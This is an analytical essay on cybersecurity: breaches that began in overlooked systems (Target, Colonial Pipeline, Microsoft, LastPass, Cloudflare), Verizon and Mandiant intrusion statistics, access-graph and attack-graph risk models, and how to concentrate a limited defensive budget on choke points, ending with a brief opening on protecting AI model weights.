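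The cost looks modest for each company. FERC counted 1,673 US organisations that must comply and estimated their paperwork costs at about $15,000 each over three years. For the 406 small ones, it added a one-time cost of about $19,000. Time is the larger problem. A draft of NERC's *CIP-003-11 Implementation Plan* (2024) gave companies 36 months to comply because they would have to hire and train staff, buy equipment and in some cases rearrange their networks. According to Folkerth (2026) in *The Lighthouse*, published by the regional grid body ReliabilityFirst, the standard takes effect on 1 July 2029, nearly seven years after the review.

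Until then, companies are working under an earlier revision, CIP-003-9, which ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP March 2026 Update Letter* (2026) listed as taking effect on 1 April 2026. When FERC approved it in March 2023, acting chairman Willie Phillips said in a statement published by Utility Dive that the vast majority of grid assets were low-impact and that their number would only grow. CIP-003-9 requires companies to detect malicious traffic only on vendor connections, so an intruder who reaches a low-impact site by any other route is outside that requirement until the summer of 2029.

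## Breaches that began in systems thought unimportant

In several well-documented breaches, intruders reached something valuable through an account or machine that its owner had hardly thought about. The best-known is the breach of the US retailer Target, which had recently passed an assessment under the payment card industry's security standard.

### A contractor's billing access

In November 2013, intruders entered Target's network with credentials they had stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor. Fazio used its access for electronic billing, contracts and project management. Target seems to have regarded such access as routine, since a former Target vendor manager said the company rarely asked low-level contractors for a second proof of identity. This account comes from a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013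 Target Data Breach* (2014), which relies on press coverage and security firms' analyses because Target had not yet finished its own investigation.

The contractor's credentials probably gave access to an external billing system. A former member of Target's security team thought the company had probably not fully isolated this system from the rest of its network, but the public reports do not establish how the intruders got from there to the cash registers. Weak segmentation became more plausible in 2015, when the journalist Brian Krebs published findings from a confidential test that Verizon's consultants had run for Target just after the breach. Once inside the network, the testers found almost nothing to limit which machines they could contact. They took over a deli scale in one store and used it to communicate with cash registers in another.

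The intruders took details of about 40 million payment cards, as well as names, addresses and other personal information for up to 70 million customers. They first entered on 12 November, had infected most of the cash registers by the end of the month, and began sending data out on 2 December. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

An assessor had certified in September that Target met the payment card security standard. The standard required two-factor authentication for remote access to payment networks, and the billing system had no formal connection with card payments. But the whole network is in scope if its segmentation doesn't work. If Target's segmentation was as weak as the evidence suggests, whoever set the scope should have included the billing system.

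Target afterwards ended suppliers' access to the affected server, improved its network segmentation, asked more users for a second proof of identity and reset 445,000 passwords. In a 2017 settlement with 47 states and the District of Columbia, it also agreed to keep card data separate from the rest of its network. These changes mostly concern connections, but Target also missed a chance to stop the theft after it had begun. Its security software raised several alarms about the programs sending the data out, and according to the Senate Commerce Committee, the security team apparently did not act on them.

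### Accounts left over from earlier work

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel that the US East Coast uses. In late April 2021, criminals entered its office network through a remote-access account that employees no longer used. Joseph Blount, then chief executive, told a Senate committee that the account "was not intended to be in use", and that it required a password but no second proof of identity. The company seems to have overlooked the account rather than judged it unimportant, but either way the intruders were able to use it.

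The account gave the criminals access to the office network, where they copied about 100 gigabytes of data and then encrypted files for ransom. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, told Bloomberg there was no sign they had got into the systems that operate the pipeline. Colonial itself stopped the flow of fuel. An employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May, and by 6:10 a.m. staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipe.

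Blount said they did this to keep the malicious software from spreading to the control network, if it had not already done so. CNN, citing people briefed on the matter, reported that the company acted because the attack had disabled its billing system and it feared it could not work out what to charge. Both explanations could be true. On Blount's account, the company halted deliveries because staff could not quickly rule out a route from the offices to the pumps. If CNN's sources were right, the company needed its billing system to deliver fuel and had probably underrated that system's importance.

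Colonial restarted the pipeline on 12 May, after paying a ransom of about $4.4 million. It closed the old account and added what Blount called further layers of protection. The Transportation Security Administration, which regulates pipeline security, later told operators to divide their networks so that the pipeline controls could keep working safely if the office systems were compromised.

A leftover account also let intruders into Microsoft in late November 2023. The intruders belonged to a group that the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft, they took over an account that had no multifactor authentication, in an old test environment not used for production. They then found an old test application that still had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate environment and used it to give themselves access to employees' mailboxes.

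The intruders read several mailboxes, including those of senior executives and of cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft said in its first public notice, in January 2024, that they had initially been looking for what the company knew about them. By March, Microsoft had reported that they used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code and internal systems.

The test application could grant access to corporate email, so under Microsoft's clean source principle it needed either the same protection as corporate email or fewer privileges. Microsoft says that if the same team set up the test environment today, company policy would require the second proof of identity. That would make the account harder to take over, but would leave the application's privileges unchanged. Microsoft later addressed leftover systems more directly, reporting in September 2024 that it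 had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive cloud environments, which suggests how many an organisation of that size can accumulate.

### Systems with nothing worth stealing

LastPass stores its customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In August 2022, an intruder went through an engineer's work laptop to get into the company's development environment, where engineers write and test software. The chief executive, Karim Toubba, told customers in September that this environment had "no direct connectivity" to the live service and contained no customer data. Both statements appear to have been correct, but they did not rule out an indirect connection.

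The intruder had copied 14 of about 200 collections of source code, which included some internal credentials. A few of these could help open the company's backups in cloud storage. LastPass had encrypted those credentials, and only four senior engineers had access to the keys, so the intruder broke into one engineer's home computer. There the intruder obtained the master password to the engineer's work vault, which contained the keys. The backups held customers' contact details, the addresses of websites they used and copies of their encrypted vaults.

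Britain's data protection regulator, which fined LastPass's UK company £1.2 million in 2025, found that the intruder had combined what he took in the two break-ins. If so, the development environment and the home computer each gave him only part of what he needed to reach the backups. A diagram of what an intruder could reach from each system alone would therefore show no route to them. To find the route he used, LastPass would have had to consider what an intruder could do with access to both systems.

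LastPass responded thoroughly to the August break-in, but its response did not cover the intruder's whole route. The company shut down the development environment and built a new one, but the intruder already had the copied credentials. The intruder was active in the cloud storage until late October, several weeks after Toubba told customers that the incident was contained. LastPass then replaced the exposed credentials and helped the engineer secure his home network, which it had presumably never counted among its own systems.

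Attackers can use even a device as easily overlooked as a webcam. In March 2025, the security consultancy S-RM described an attack on an unnamed client by the ransomware group Akira. The attackers got in through a remote-access system and moved to a server, where security software blocked their ransomware. They had noticed some webcams and a fingerprint scanner on the network, so they took over a webcam, which could not run the security software, and used it to encrypt files on other machines.

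The client presumably thought of the webcam as office equipment, and nobody was monitoring its network traffic. It was on the same network as the file servers, although it had no need to contact them. S-RM did not publish a list of what the client changed, but it advised companies to put such devices on a separate part of the network, install updates, replace default passwords and switch the devices off when nobody needs them. The attackers did not first get in through the webcam, so the case is weak evidence about how intrusions begin. It does show that a network's weakest machine can matter after a defence elsewhere has worked.

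### An intruder who got less far

Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, also overlooked some old credentials, but it lost much less. In October 2023, someone broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all but missed four out of thousands. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by the Cloudflare executives Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, explains that staff mistakenly believed the four were unused.

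Three of the credentials gave access to an internal wiki, a database of software bugs and a store of source code. The fourth gave access to the cloud environment that ran Cloudflare's app marketplace. The intruder used that credential too but got no further, because the environment was segmented from customer data and the company's global network.

He read 202 of about 194,000 wiki pages and 36 of some two million bug reports, concentrating on passwords, remote access and how the network was run. He also downloaded 76 source code repositories to a server he had taken over inside the company. Cloudflare could not tell whether the code had left its network, so it assumed the code had. He then tried to reach a management server in a São Paulo data centre that had not yet opened. He could try only because one access rule was not in force, and the server refused him.

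On 23 November the attacker added an account he was using to a group of administrators, which set off an alarm two minutes later. Staff disabled the account within 35 minutes of the alarm, and his last recorded activity was the next morning. Cloudflare found no evidence that he had reached customer databases, encryption keys or the global network.

Prince and colleagues credit the company's access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys with limiting the intruder's movement. Logs of failed attempts on several other internal systems support this explanation, and an outside firm, CrowdStrike, found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. But the intruder had persistent access to the server for only two days, while Target's intruders had more than a month. The alarm may therefore explain some of the difference between the outcomes, though it is hard to say how much.

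Cloudflare contained the intruder but still had extensive work to do. It replaced more than 5,000 credentials, physically separated its test systems, examined 4,893 machines for traces of the intruder and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. It sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers, who found nothing, and replaced it anyway. This work was the company's highest priority for over a month, mainly because the wiki pages and source code might help the intruder find another way in.

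### What the cases cannot show

These intrusions are famous because the intruder reached something valuable, or at least made a serious attempt. If an intruder takes over a forgotten test account that gives access to nothing else, the owner may never notice and has little reason to publish anything. A collection of famous breaches therefore leaves out most such cases, and without them nobody can calculate how often a non-critical system leads to a critical asset. Cloudflare's account corrects for this only slightly, because companies are probably more willing to describe an intrusion they contained well.

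Even a complete list of intrusions could make non-critical systems look riskier than they are, because most systems are non-critical. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems, of which 50 are critical, and 90 of its 100 intrusions begin in non-critical ones. That is about 0.09 intrusions per non-critical system (90 ÷ 950) and 0.2 per critical system (10 ÷ 50), so any given critical system is about twice as likely to be the entry point.

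Despite that calculation, the company would still need to protect the other 950 systems, since 90 of its intrusions began there. The share of intrusions that start in a class of systems differs from the risk to each system in that class, and anyone setting a security budget needs to know both.

Hindsight is another difficulty, because almost any entry point looks neglected after a breach. No published document shows that Target rated its contractor's access as low-risk, or that S-RM's client rated its webcam at all. People infer from the weak protection that the owner thought the system unimportant, but protection can be weak for other reasons, such as cost or a half-finished upgrade. The evidence is better for Colonial and Cloudflare, whose executives said publicly what the company had believed about the accounts.

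### How intrusions begin in larger samples

Two annual reports cover enough cases to support some general conclusions about intrusions. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) collects cases from nearly a hundred organisations, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, counting only cases where an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025.

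Verizon calculates its shares from about 20,000 breaches, excluding those due to employees' errors and misuse. Mandiant bases its shares on the investigations in which it could identify how the intruder got in, including those involving malicious insiders.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in software | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing messages | 16% | 6% (email only) |
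| Deception in live conversation | 6% | 11% (voice calls only) |
| Access obtained by another group | no separate figure | 10% |
| Compromise of a third party | counted differently | 5% |

The reports give very similar figures for software flaws, but the other rows are only roughly comparable. For example, Verizon's category for live deception can include an exchange of emails, whereas Mandiant's figure covers phone calls. Definitions also affect the trends. Verizon's share for credentials fell from 22 to 13 per cent in a year, but it would have fallen only to 16 per cent if Verizon had not started counting live deception separately.

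Neither report records how important the owner considered the system that the intruder entered first. Verizon classifies the systems involved by type, such as web server or laptop, but a web server might run a company's payments or host an abandoned test page. The tables therefore cannot show what share of intrusions begin in systems thought unimportant.

The intruders in the famous breaches at Target, Colonial, Microsoft and Cloudflare all began by signing in with working credentials, but in larger samples intruders start much more often by exploiting software flaws. The famous cases look more typical when later steps are also counted, because Verizon finds credential abuse at some point in 39 per cent of breaches. Credentials may be more important for lateral movement than for first entry.

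Mandiant also provides some evidence against the idea that intruders mostly enter through neglected systems. The three flaws it saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were in large business platforms that give central access to a company's finances, operations or internal documents. Few owners would call these platforms unimportant. Intruders value them for what they contain and as a base for moving further into the network, so a system can be both a critical asset and a stepping stone.

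Verizon reports third-party involvement in 48 per cent of breaches, up from 30 per cent a year earlier, while Mandiant attributes only 5 per cent of intrusions to a compromised third party. Verizon's definition is much wider, since it includes any breach that relied on a flaw in a supplier's product and any theft of data that a supplier was storing. Only its third category, a supplier with a connection into the victim's network, matches the Target case, which Verizon uses as its example. A single breach can also fall into several categories, as with the 2025 thefts of customer data through Salesloft's Drift application. The 48 per cent figure is good evidence that companies depend heavily on their suppliers, but it does not mean that half of all breaches come through a supplier's connection to the victim's network.

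Mandiant's figures on handed-over access come closest to measuring how often a minor problem turns into a major one. Some criminal groups specialise in getting into many organisations by crude means, such as fake browser updates, and then pass the access to another group. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports such handovers in 30 per cent of ransomware cases. The median time between the first group's entry and the second group's gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group may wait much longer before acting, so defenders can still have time to respond.

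Mandiant recommends treating low-impact alerts as critical. That makes sense for a business deciding whether to investigate one infected laptop, but a company that marks every alert as critical still has to decide which to deal with first. The evidence is also about alerts that looked minor, which may have come from important machines.

During research on mining, energy and utility companies, Verizon found 45,000 to 50,000 obsolete wireless modems between June and October 2025 whose management pages were open to the internet. Businesses often installed such modems to connect sensors at remote sites. Attackers use them as relays to hide the origin of attacks on other victims, so the owner may suffer little harm and have little reason to replace them. Attackers may have taken over far fewer modems than were exposed.

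Both samples also have selection problems. A breach enters Verizon's data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it and a contributor could obtain the details. Verizon gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point for its breach figures, but this covers only random sampling error and cannot correct for breaches that nobody discovered. In an appendix, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to treat the shares as probabilities. If 31 per cent of recorded breaches start with a software flaw, a company does not necessarily have a 31 per cent chance of being attacked that way. Mandiant's sample is further limited to organisations that called in Mandiant.

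### Connections and values

In all six cases, the owner was wrong about a connection or had lost track of one. Mistakes about value are harder to find. Target knew that card numbers were valuable, Microsoft surely knew that its executives' email was sensitive, and S-RM's client was probably right that its webcam was worth very little. Target and Microsoft were mistaken about what a billing account and a test application could give access to.

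The Colonial breach fits less well. The old account was a forgotten connection, but the shutdown also raises the question of how important the office network was. If the company could not deliver fuel without its billing system, it had misjudged that network's importance too, and closing the account would not have corrected that mistake.

LastPass is hard to classify because its development environment contained credentials, which are useful almost entirely for the access they give. One could say that the company underrated those credentials or that it missed a connection between the development environment and the backups, but both describe the same mistake. Anyone reviewing the development environment needed to ask what its stored credentials could open, because a review that looked only for customer data would have found none and rated the environment low.

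Cloudflare misjudged the connections that three credentials provided, but it had properly isolated the marketplace environment, and the remaining credential did no further harm there. It also seems to have judged the value of its source code soundly. Prince and colleagues write that Cloudflare has long considered its code less precious than other software companies consider theirs, since it publishes much of it anyway. When the intruder copied some, they were mainly concerned about any credentials and flaws it might contain.

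"Misjudged" may also be too strong a word for some of these mistakes, since it implies that somebody considered the connection and got it wrong. Colonial did not intend its old account to be in use, and Cloudflare had intended to replace every stolen credential. Microsoft's test environment predated the stricter rules it had by 2023. A better method of rating systems would have helped these companies only if it had led them to check what was still active. Target had a different problem, because its software detected the intruders and the staff apparently did nothing.

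The pattern partly reflects how people choose the cases. A breach that passes through an unimportant system to reach an important one needs a connection that the owner failed to block, so a collection of such breaches will contain mistakes about connections. Mistakes about value produce a different kind of breach, in which the intruder takes something the owner had not thought worth guarding, as Stoll's intruder did with the unclassified abstracts of US Army war plans.

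## What a system can reach, and where a limited budget should go

The owners of the breached systems mostly knew what their data was worth but had lost track of which connections led to it. An access graph records those connections. It extends the diagram of the accountant's office to a whole organisation, with points for user accounts as well as computers.

Accounts need their own points because intruders move through them. When an administrator logs in to a laptop, whoever controls the laptop can act as that administrator, so an arrow runs from the laptop to the account. An arrow also runs from the account to each machine it can administer. Other people log in to those machines, and the chain continues through their accounts. Long chains can form without any obvious mistake, since each login and permission may have a good reason.

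John Lambert made this point in an April 2015 Microsoft blog post, *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*. Defenders list their machines by importance, while an intruder breaks into whatever machine he can and looks for others he can reach from it. In Lambert's example, hundreds of employees log in to one shared server, and an intruder who controls it can collect their credentials. Two of those employees administer the workstations of people who administer the company's most valuable machine. Lambert concluded that every machine along such a chain needs as much protection as the one at its end, which is the clean source principle again.

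Lambert's remark caught on. In *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, Robbins recounts that a year later he and two colleagues released BloodHound, a free program that draws access graphs of corporate networks. It finds routes in seconds that used to take days or weeks to work out, and both attackers and defenders can run it. A speaker in Neo4j's *BloodHound* thought no talk on attack graphs was complete without Lambert's line, though Neo4j makes the database BloodHound uses and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

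### Putting a number on a route

On a large network, an intruder could in principle get almost anywhere, so defenders also want to know how likely each route is. The published methods give each arrow a probability, the chance that an intruder who has reached its start can get to its end. Multiplying the probabilities along a route gives the chance that an intruder can complete it.

*Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011), a report for NIST, describes a company with two servers, each with one known flaw. Anyone on the internet can contact the web server, but only the web server can contact the database server, which holds sensitive data behind a second firewall. The report estimates the chance of breaking into the web server at 0.2 and the chance of getting from there into the database at 0.6, so an intruder reaches the database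 with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The database flaw scores 8.5 out of 10 on the industry's severity scale, yet it adds little risk here because an intruder would first have to break into the web server, which is unlikely.

They then add the employees' workstations, which can also contact the database and have a flaw in their web browsers. An employee might visit a malicious website (0.8), or might visit the company's own web server after the intruder has taken it over (0.5). Either kind of visit gives the intruder a 0.9 chance of taking over the workstation. When two routes are independent and have probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one succeeds is

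1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

For the two kinds of visit, this gives 1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82. Multiplying by 0.9 gives a 0.74 chance that the intruder gets a workstation.

The same formula gives the wrong answer for the database. The route through the web server has a probability of 0.12, and the route through the workstations has a probability of 0.74 × 0.6 = 0.44. The formula combines these to give 0.51, but NIST's figure is 0.47. Most of the difference arises because both routes end with the same attack on the same flaw. The formula counts a failed attack from the web server and a later one from a workstation as two independent attempts, while the model allows only one. The routes also overlap to a smaller extent because success at the web server improves the intruder's chances at the workstations.

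Both routes may share the attack on the database, so the correct calculation counts it only once. The intruder fails at the web server with probability 0.8 and must then rely on a malicious website, which gets him a workstation with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The chance that he gets neither machine is therefore 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224, and the chance that he gets at least one is 0.776. Multiplying by 0.6 for the database attack gives 0.47.

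NIST took its method from *A Sound and Practical Approach to Quantifying Security Risk in Enterprise Networks* (Homer, Ou and Schmidt, 2009), which works through every combination of outcomes for the steps that routes share. The method counts only routes that never return to the same point. Otherwise, if A led to B and B led back to A, the calculation could raise an intruder's chance of reaching A because the intruder had already reached it.

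Singhal and Ou use the results to compare possible repairs. The figures are the probabilities that an intruder takes over each machine.

| Repair | Web server | Workstations | Database server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Repair web server | 0 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Repair database | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Repair workstations | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Block workstations from database | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.12 |

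(With the web server repaired, the inputs give 0.72 for the workstations, so the printed 0.74 seems to be a slip.)

Repairing the web server hardly helps the database, even though outsiders can contact the web server directly. Repairing the workstations cuts the database's risk by about three quarters. A firewall rule that stops the workstations from contacting the database cuts it by the same amount, but doesn't make the workstations any safer. Repairing the database brings its calculated risk to zero, which favours starting with the valuable system. But that figure covers only the known flaw, and the repair might take the database offline and cost the company revenue.

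The inputs are much less precise than results given to two decimal places. Singhal and Ou convert a published rating of how hard each flaw is to exploit into 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, and whoever runs the analysis supplies the figures for employees' browsing. Homer and colleagues reply that rough numbers can still support comparisons. A defender may not care about the difference between 30 and 35 per cent but will notice one between 30 and 90. By that standard, a difference between 0.47 and 0.43 means very little, but one between 0.47 and 0.12 is probably worth acting on.

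Homer and colleagues also give an example in which the machine deepest in the network, a database, is the most likely to be compromised. The database accepts connections from a web server and two groups of workstations, through three different programs, each with its own flaw. Each attack has a 0.75 chance of success. The two machines that face the internet are each compromised with probability 0.75, but the database is compromised with probability 0.83 because an intruder can reach it by any of three routes. An administrator who ranked the machines' risk by their distance from the internet would have put the database near the bottom.

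Exact calculation becomes slow as the number of connections grows. In Homer and colleagues' tests, the calculation for a network of eight machines that could all contact one another took over 500 times as long as for a similar network of five.

### Heat-ray: reach in a large organisation

In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) counted the machines an intruder could reach, without using attack probabilities. They studied one large, unnamed organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007. Its graph contained 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups (sets of accounts that share permissions), connected by about 4.5 million arrows.

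The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that somebody had logged in to. From 981 of them, an intruder could have taken over more than 1,000 others using only existing logins and permissions, without exploiting any further software flaws. This assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines. Even if no login ever recurred, an intruder starting from a typical machine could have taken over more than 700 others within a day.

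The Heat-ray program looks for a small set of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. It estimates how many of the shortest routes between machines use each arrow, then gives an administrator a list of the changes likely to help most. The administrator accepts some changes and rejects others, usually those that would remove access people need for their work. The program uses these decisions to estimate which other changes would disrupt people's work, then draws up a new list.

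The changes that the researchers accepted were fairly mundane:

- Some machines gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members. The researchers removed these rights and restored them only for accounts that had actually logged in.
- Automated scripts logged in to many machines using an account with power over all of them, so an intruder on any one machine could take over the rest. The remedy was to run the scripts through temporary accounts that each worked on only one machine.
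- Administrators used powerful accounts on machines where they did not need them. The researchers restricted most such accounts to a single secure machine.

The first round of 78 changes to group rights and scripts reduced the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 453. After ten rounds, 41 were left, a fall of 96 per cent. The researchers had accepted 1,745 of the program's 9,000 proposals, and the whole exercise took them less than three hours. Some dangerous starting points will probably always remain, because administrators of thousands of machines have to log in somewhere.

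They also tried some rules of thumb, allowing each rule as many proposals of its kind as Heat-ray had made.

| Method | Dangerous starting points per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No change | 981 |
| Limit the most powerful accounts to one machine each | about 776 |
| Remove rights from groups with many members and many machines | about 503 |
| Both rules together | about 240 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

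Heat-ray worked on both groups and logins, so the combined rule is the fairest comparison. It still left nearly six times as many dangerous starting points as Heat-ray did. These rules rank each account or group by its own features, much like the inventories Lambert criticised, so they can miss an ordinary-looking permission that joins two large parts of the network. An even simpler rule, targeting the largest groups, achieved almost nothing, because only 2.4 per cent of the 3,000 largest had administrator rights anywhere.

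The result comes from one organisation, and the researchers measured the improvement on the graph rather than by counting intrusions. Dunagan and colleagues tried to reduce everybody's reach, without asking for a list of critical assets, because they argued that a large organisation cannot tolerate the loss of thousands of ordinary desktops. A company that cared mostly about one database might choose different arrows to remove.

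### The case for concentrating protection

Money and attention are limited, so an organisation that tries to protect everything may protect nothing well. If staff spend a week cleaning up group permissions, for example, they can't spend that week securing the server with the tax records. Watching everything closely also produces false alarms. A few designated assets are easier to defend because a named person can know them thoroughly, test them often and be accountable for them.

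John Kindervag, the analyst who popularised zero trust, tells organisations to begin with a "protect surface", the small set of data, applications, assets and services that they most need to protect. An organisation can know this set completely, but it has little hope of knowing its whole attack surface, which includes everything an intruder might try and grows with every new device. Kindervag's next step is to map how traffic moves to and from the protect surface, so even his approach needs part of the access graph, traced backwards from the asset.

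Economists have also given reasons for restraint. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), ask how much a company should pay to protect one set of information. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more. Let L be the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, so that the expected loss is vL. If spending an amount z lowers the probability of success to S(z, v), the company's net gain is

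(v − S(z, v))L − z

A company should keep spending until the next dollar saves only a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of the function S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount is at most 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. In these cases, a company that expects to lose $1 million should spend at most about $370,000 on prevention, and often much less. Active Cyber (2026), a security website, still described the model as a widely applied benchmark.

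The 37 per cent limit depends on how quickly spending reduces risk. Gordon and Loeb assumed diminishing returns, and left open whether the limit held for every function that met their conditions. Kjell Hausken found the first exceptions by relaxing some of those conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), kept all the conditions and still found cases where the best amount was close to 50 per cent. When he dropped a technical requirement about the function's smoothness, the best amount could approach 100 per cent.

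In Willemson's cases, a fixed sum would remove the threat almost entirely, and each dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the one before. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) cites a later proof that the limit holds if each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage as the last or by a smaller one, which excludes Willemson's cases. Real security spending may not meet this condition, and Willemson saw no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families described a real situation.

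The limit also covers only spending on one set of information, so it can't be used to decide where in a network to spend the money. If the accountant applied it to the reception computer and counted only the appointments diary as the potential loss, he would spend at most 37 per cent of the expected loss from the diary, even though an intruder could get from that computer to every client's tax records. To use the rule sensibly, he would have to include the tax records in the loss, weighted by the chance that an intruder gets from the computer to the records, and he needs the graph to estimate that chance.

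### Why the best place may be a choke point

Abdallah and colleagues model how a defender should divide a budget B among the arrows of a graph to protect one asset. If the defender spends x on an arrow, an intruder gets along it with probability e^(−x). The intruder takes the route to the asset with the highest chance of success. The probabilities along a route multiply, so the chance of getting through it depends only on the total spent on its arrows. If that total is three units, the chance is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent.

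The best plan spends the whole budget on a minimum cut, the smallest set of arrows whose removal would block every route. If there are N of these arrows, or choke points, the defender should put B/N on each. A theorem about graphs guarantees that N routes exist with no arrow in common, so at least one of them gets B/N or less, however the defender divides the budget. No plan can therefore hold the intruder's chance of success below e^(−B/N), and this plan reaches that limit because every route crosses the cut.

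One of the paper's examples has six arrows, each a step the intruder can take. The intruder must first get through an entrance. From there, two separate branches of two steps each lead to the same machine, and a last step leads from that machine to the asset. Every route uses the entrance and the last step, so both are choke points. A defender who has three units to spend and puts them all on either choke point, or divides them between the two, holds the intruder's chance of success to 5 per cent. If the defender spreads the money evenly over all six arrows, half a unit each, every route gets only two units and the intruder succeeds 13.5 per cent of the time.

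Under these assumptions, it is best to concentrate the budget, which supports much of the case for protecting only a few things. But the asset's value does not determine which things to protect. In this example, protecting the entrance is as good as protecting the last step. If the asset had three doors and the network had one entrance, the entrance would be three times as good a place to spend. If the network had dozens of entrances and the asset had one door, the defender should spend at the door, and simply guarding the valuable system would be the right rule. The Berkeley laboratory was not a choke point for MILNET, since Stoll's intruder had other ways in.

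The result assumes that there is only one asset, that every route to it is equally easy before any spending, and that a dollar is equally effective on every arrow. In the six-arrow example, a defender would have to pay for two branches to replace one choke point, so he should spend only on the branches if a dollar were more than twice as effective there. A company with several assets may find that they have different choke points and have to divide its budget among them.

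A choke point may also belong to another organisation, as when intruders got into Target using a contractor's credentials. Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *BASCPS*, simulate two operators whose solar generator and vehicle charging station share some risks. When one operator has only 20 per cent of the total budget and both spend rationally, letting each spend on the other's network reduces their combined losses by 88.5 per cent. That figure depends on the details of the simulation, but it seems right that a large company can sometimes protect itself best by paying for a small supplier's security.

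### How people divide the money

People often fail to concentrate their spending even when they can see the graph. In *BASCPS*, 145 Purdue University students each had 24 units to divide among the arrows of two small networks. They played ten rounds on each network, learned after every round whether the attack had succeeded, and could earn money for a successful defence. In the first network, one arrow was a choke point, and only 27 per cent of students correctly put everything on it. In the second, spending on a cross-link was useless, and only 29 per cent put nothing there.

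Practice helped a little. Over ten rounds, the average student put about one more unit on the choke point. About 32 per cent of students improved, 41 per cent did not change and 27 per cent got worse.

Abdallah and colleagues attribute part of this to people's tendency to overrate small chances and underrate large ones, which makes the first bit of protection on an undefended arrow appear to do more good than it does. In the six-arrow example, a defender with a fairly strong form of this bias would put one unit on each choke point and a quarter of a unit on each of the four branch arrows. The intruder's chance of success would rise from 5 to about 8 per cent, although the defender would think he had chosen the best plan.

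The bias cannot explain why students spent money on the useless cross-link. Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021), in *Network defense and behavioral biases*, found evidence of two other habits. Some people divide money evenly among whatever options they see. Others prefer to stop an attacker early or late, even when the attacker's progress is hidden and the order does not affect the result. They suggest that defending early reduces dread, while defending late delays bad news.

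The experiment tested students rather than security managers, and real security budgets involve more people and more argument. The students also had a complete and accurate map, which real defenders almost never have. Putting a little protection everywhere loses money in the experiment, but it may be reasonable insurance for someone who does not trust the map.

### When the map is wrong

A choke point on a network diagram can be trusted only if the diagram includes every route. Microsoft's Lambert gives the example of a person who uses the same password on two unconnected systems. An intruder who learns it on one can log in to the other, but no network diagram would show that route. He also warns against relying on old diagrams and incomplete inventories. Defenders can at least examine their whole network openly, while an intruder has to discover it piece by piece.

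When two choke points look equally good, the one nearer the asset is safer against routes that nobody has found. Suppose the six-arrow network has an unrecorded connection from the internet straight to the machine before the asset. In the model, the intruder would always succeed if the defender had put all three units on the entrance. He would succeed 61 per cent of the time with half a unit on each arrow, and 5 per cent of the time with all three units on the last step. This is a reason to guard valuable systems closely, though a barrier at the entrance has the advantage of also protecting everything else inside.

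A simple diagram of arrows also misses routes like the LastPass intruder's, which depended on combining what the intruder took from two places. Singhal and Ou's graphs can represent such a route because they show each attack as a step with a list of conditions that must all hold. But someone first has to notice that the two pieces can be combined.

Graphs also go out of date. Heat-ray used a record of about eight days, during which people changed jobs, joined groups and logged in to new machines. Because of these changes, its designers meant organisations to run it regularly. The investment models are less suited to change, because in them the defender spends the whole budget once and the intruder then attacks once. In practice, an intruder can watch where the money went and wait for a new connection to appear. A company that spent its entire budget on this year's choke points could not afford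 to keep its graph up to date, so it could not tell when they had stopped being choke points.

A previously unknown flaw can create a new arrow even if the owner changes nothing. Singhal and Ou list such flaws among the problems that their method does not yet handle well. This matters because software flaws are the most common way in for intruders in both Verizon's and Mandiant's figures, though many of those flaws were already known. In the NIST example, repairing the database reduces its risk to zero only until someone finds another flaw in it. Blocking the workstations from the database leaves a higher risk in the table, 0.12, but it would keep that route closed even if a new flaw appeared in the database or the browsers, provided that the firewall held.

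## What AI developers have chosen to protect most

AI developers have mostly focused on protecting model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer's filters, usage rules and monitoring no longer apply. The developer can't undo this theft the way it could by changing a stolen password. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

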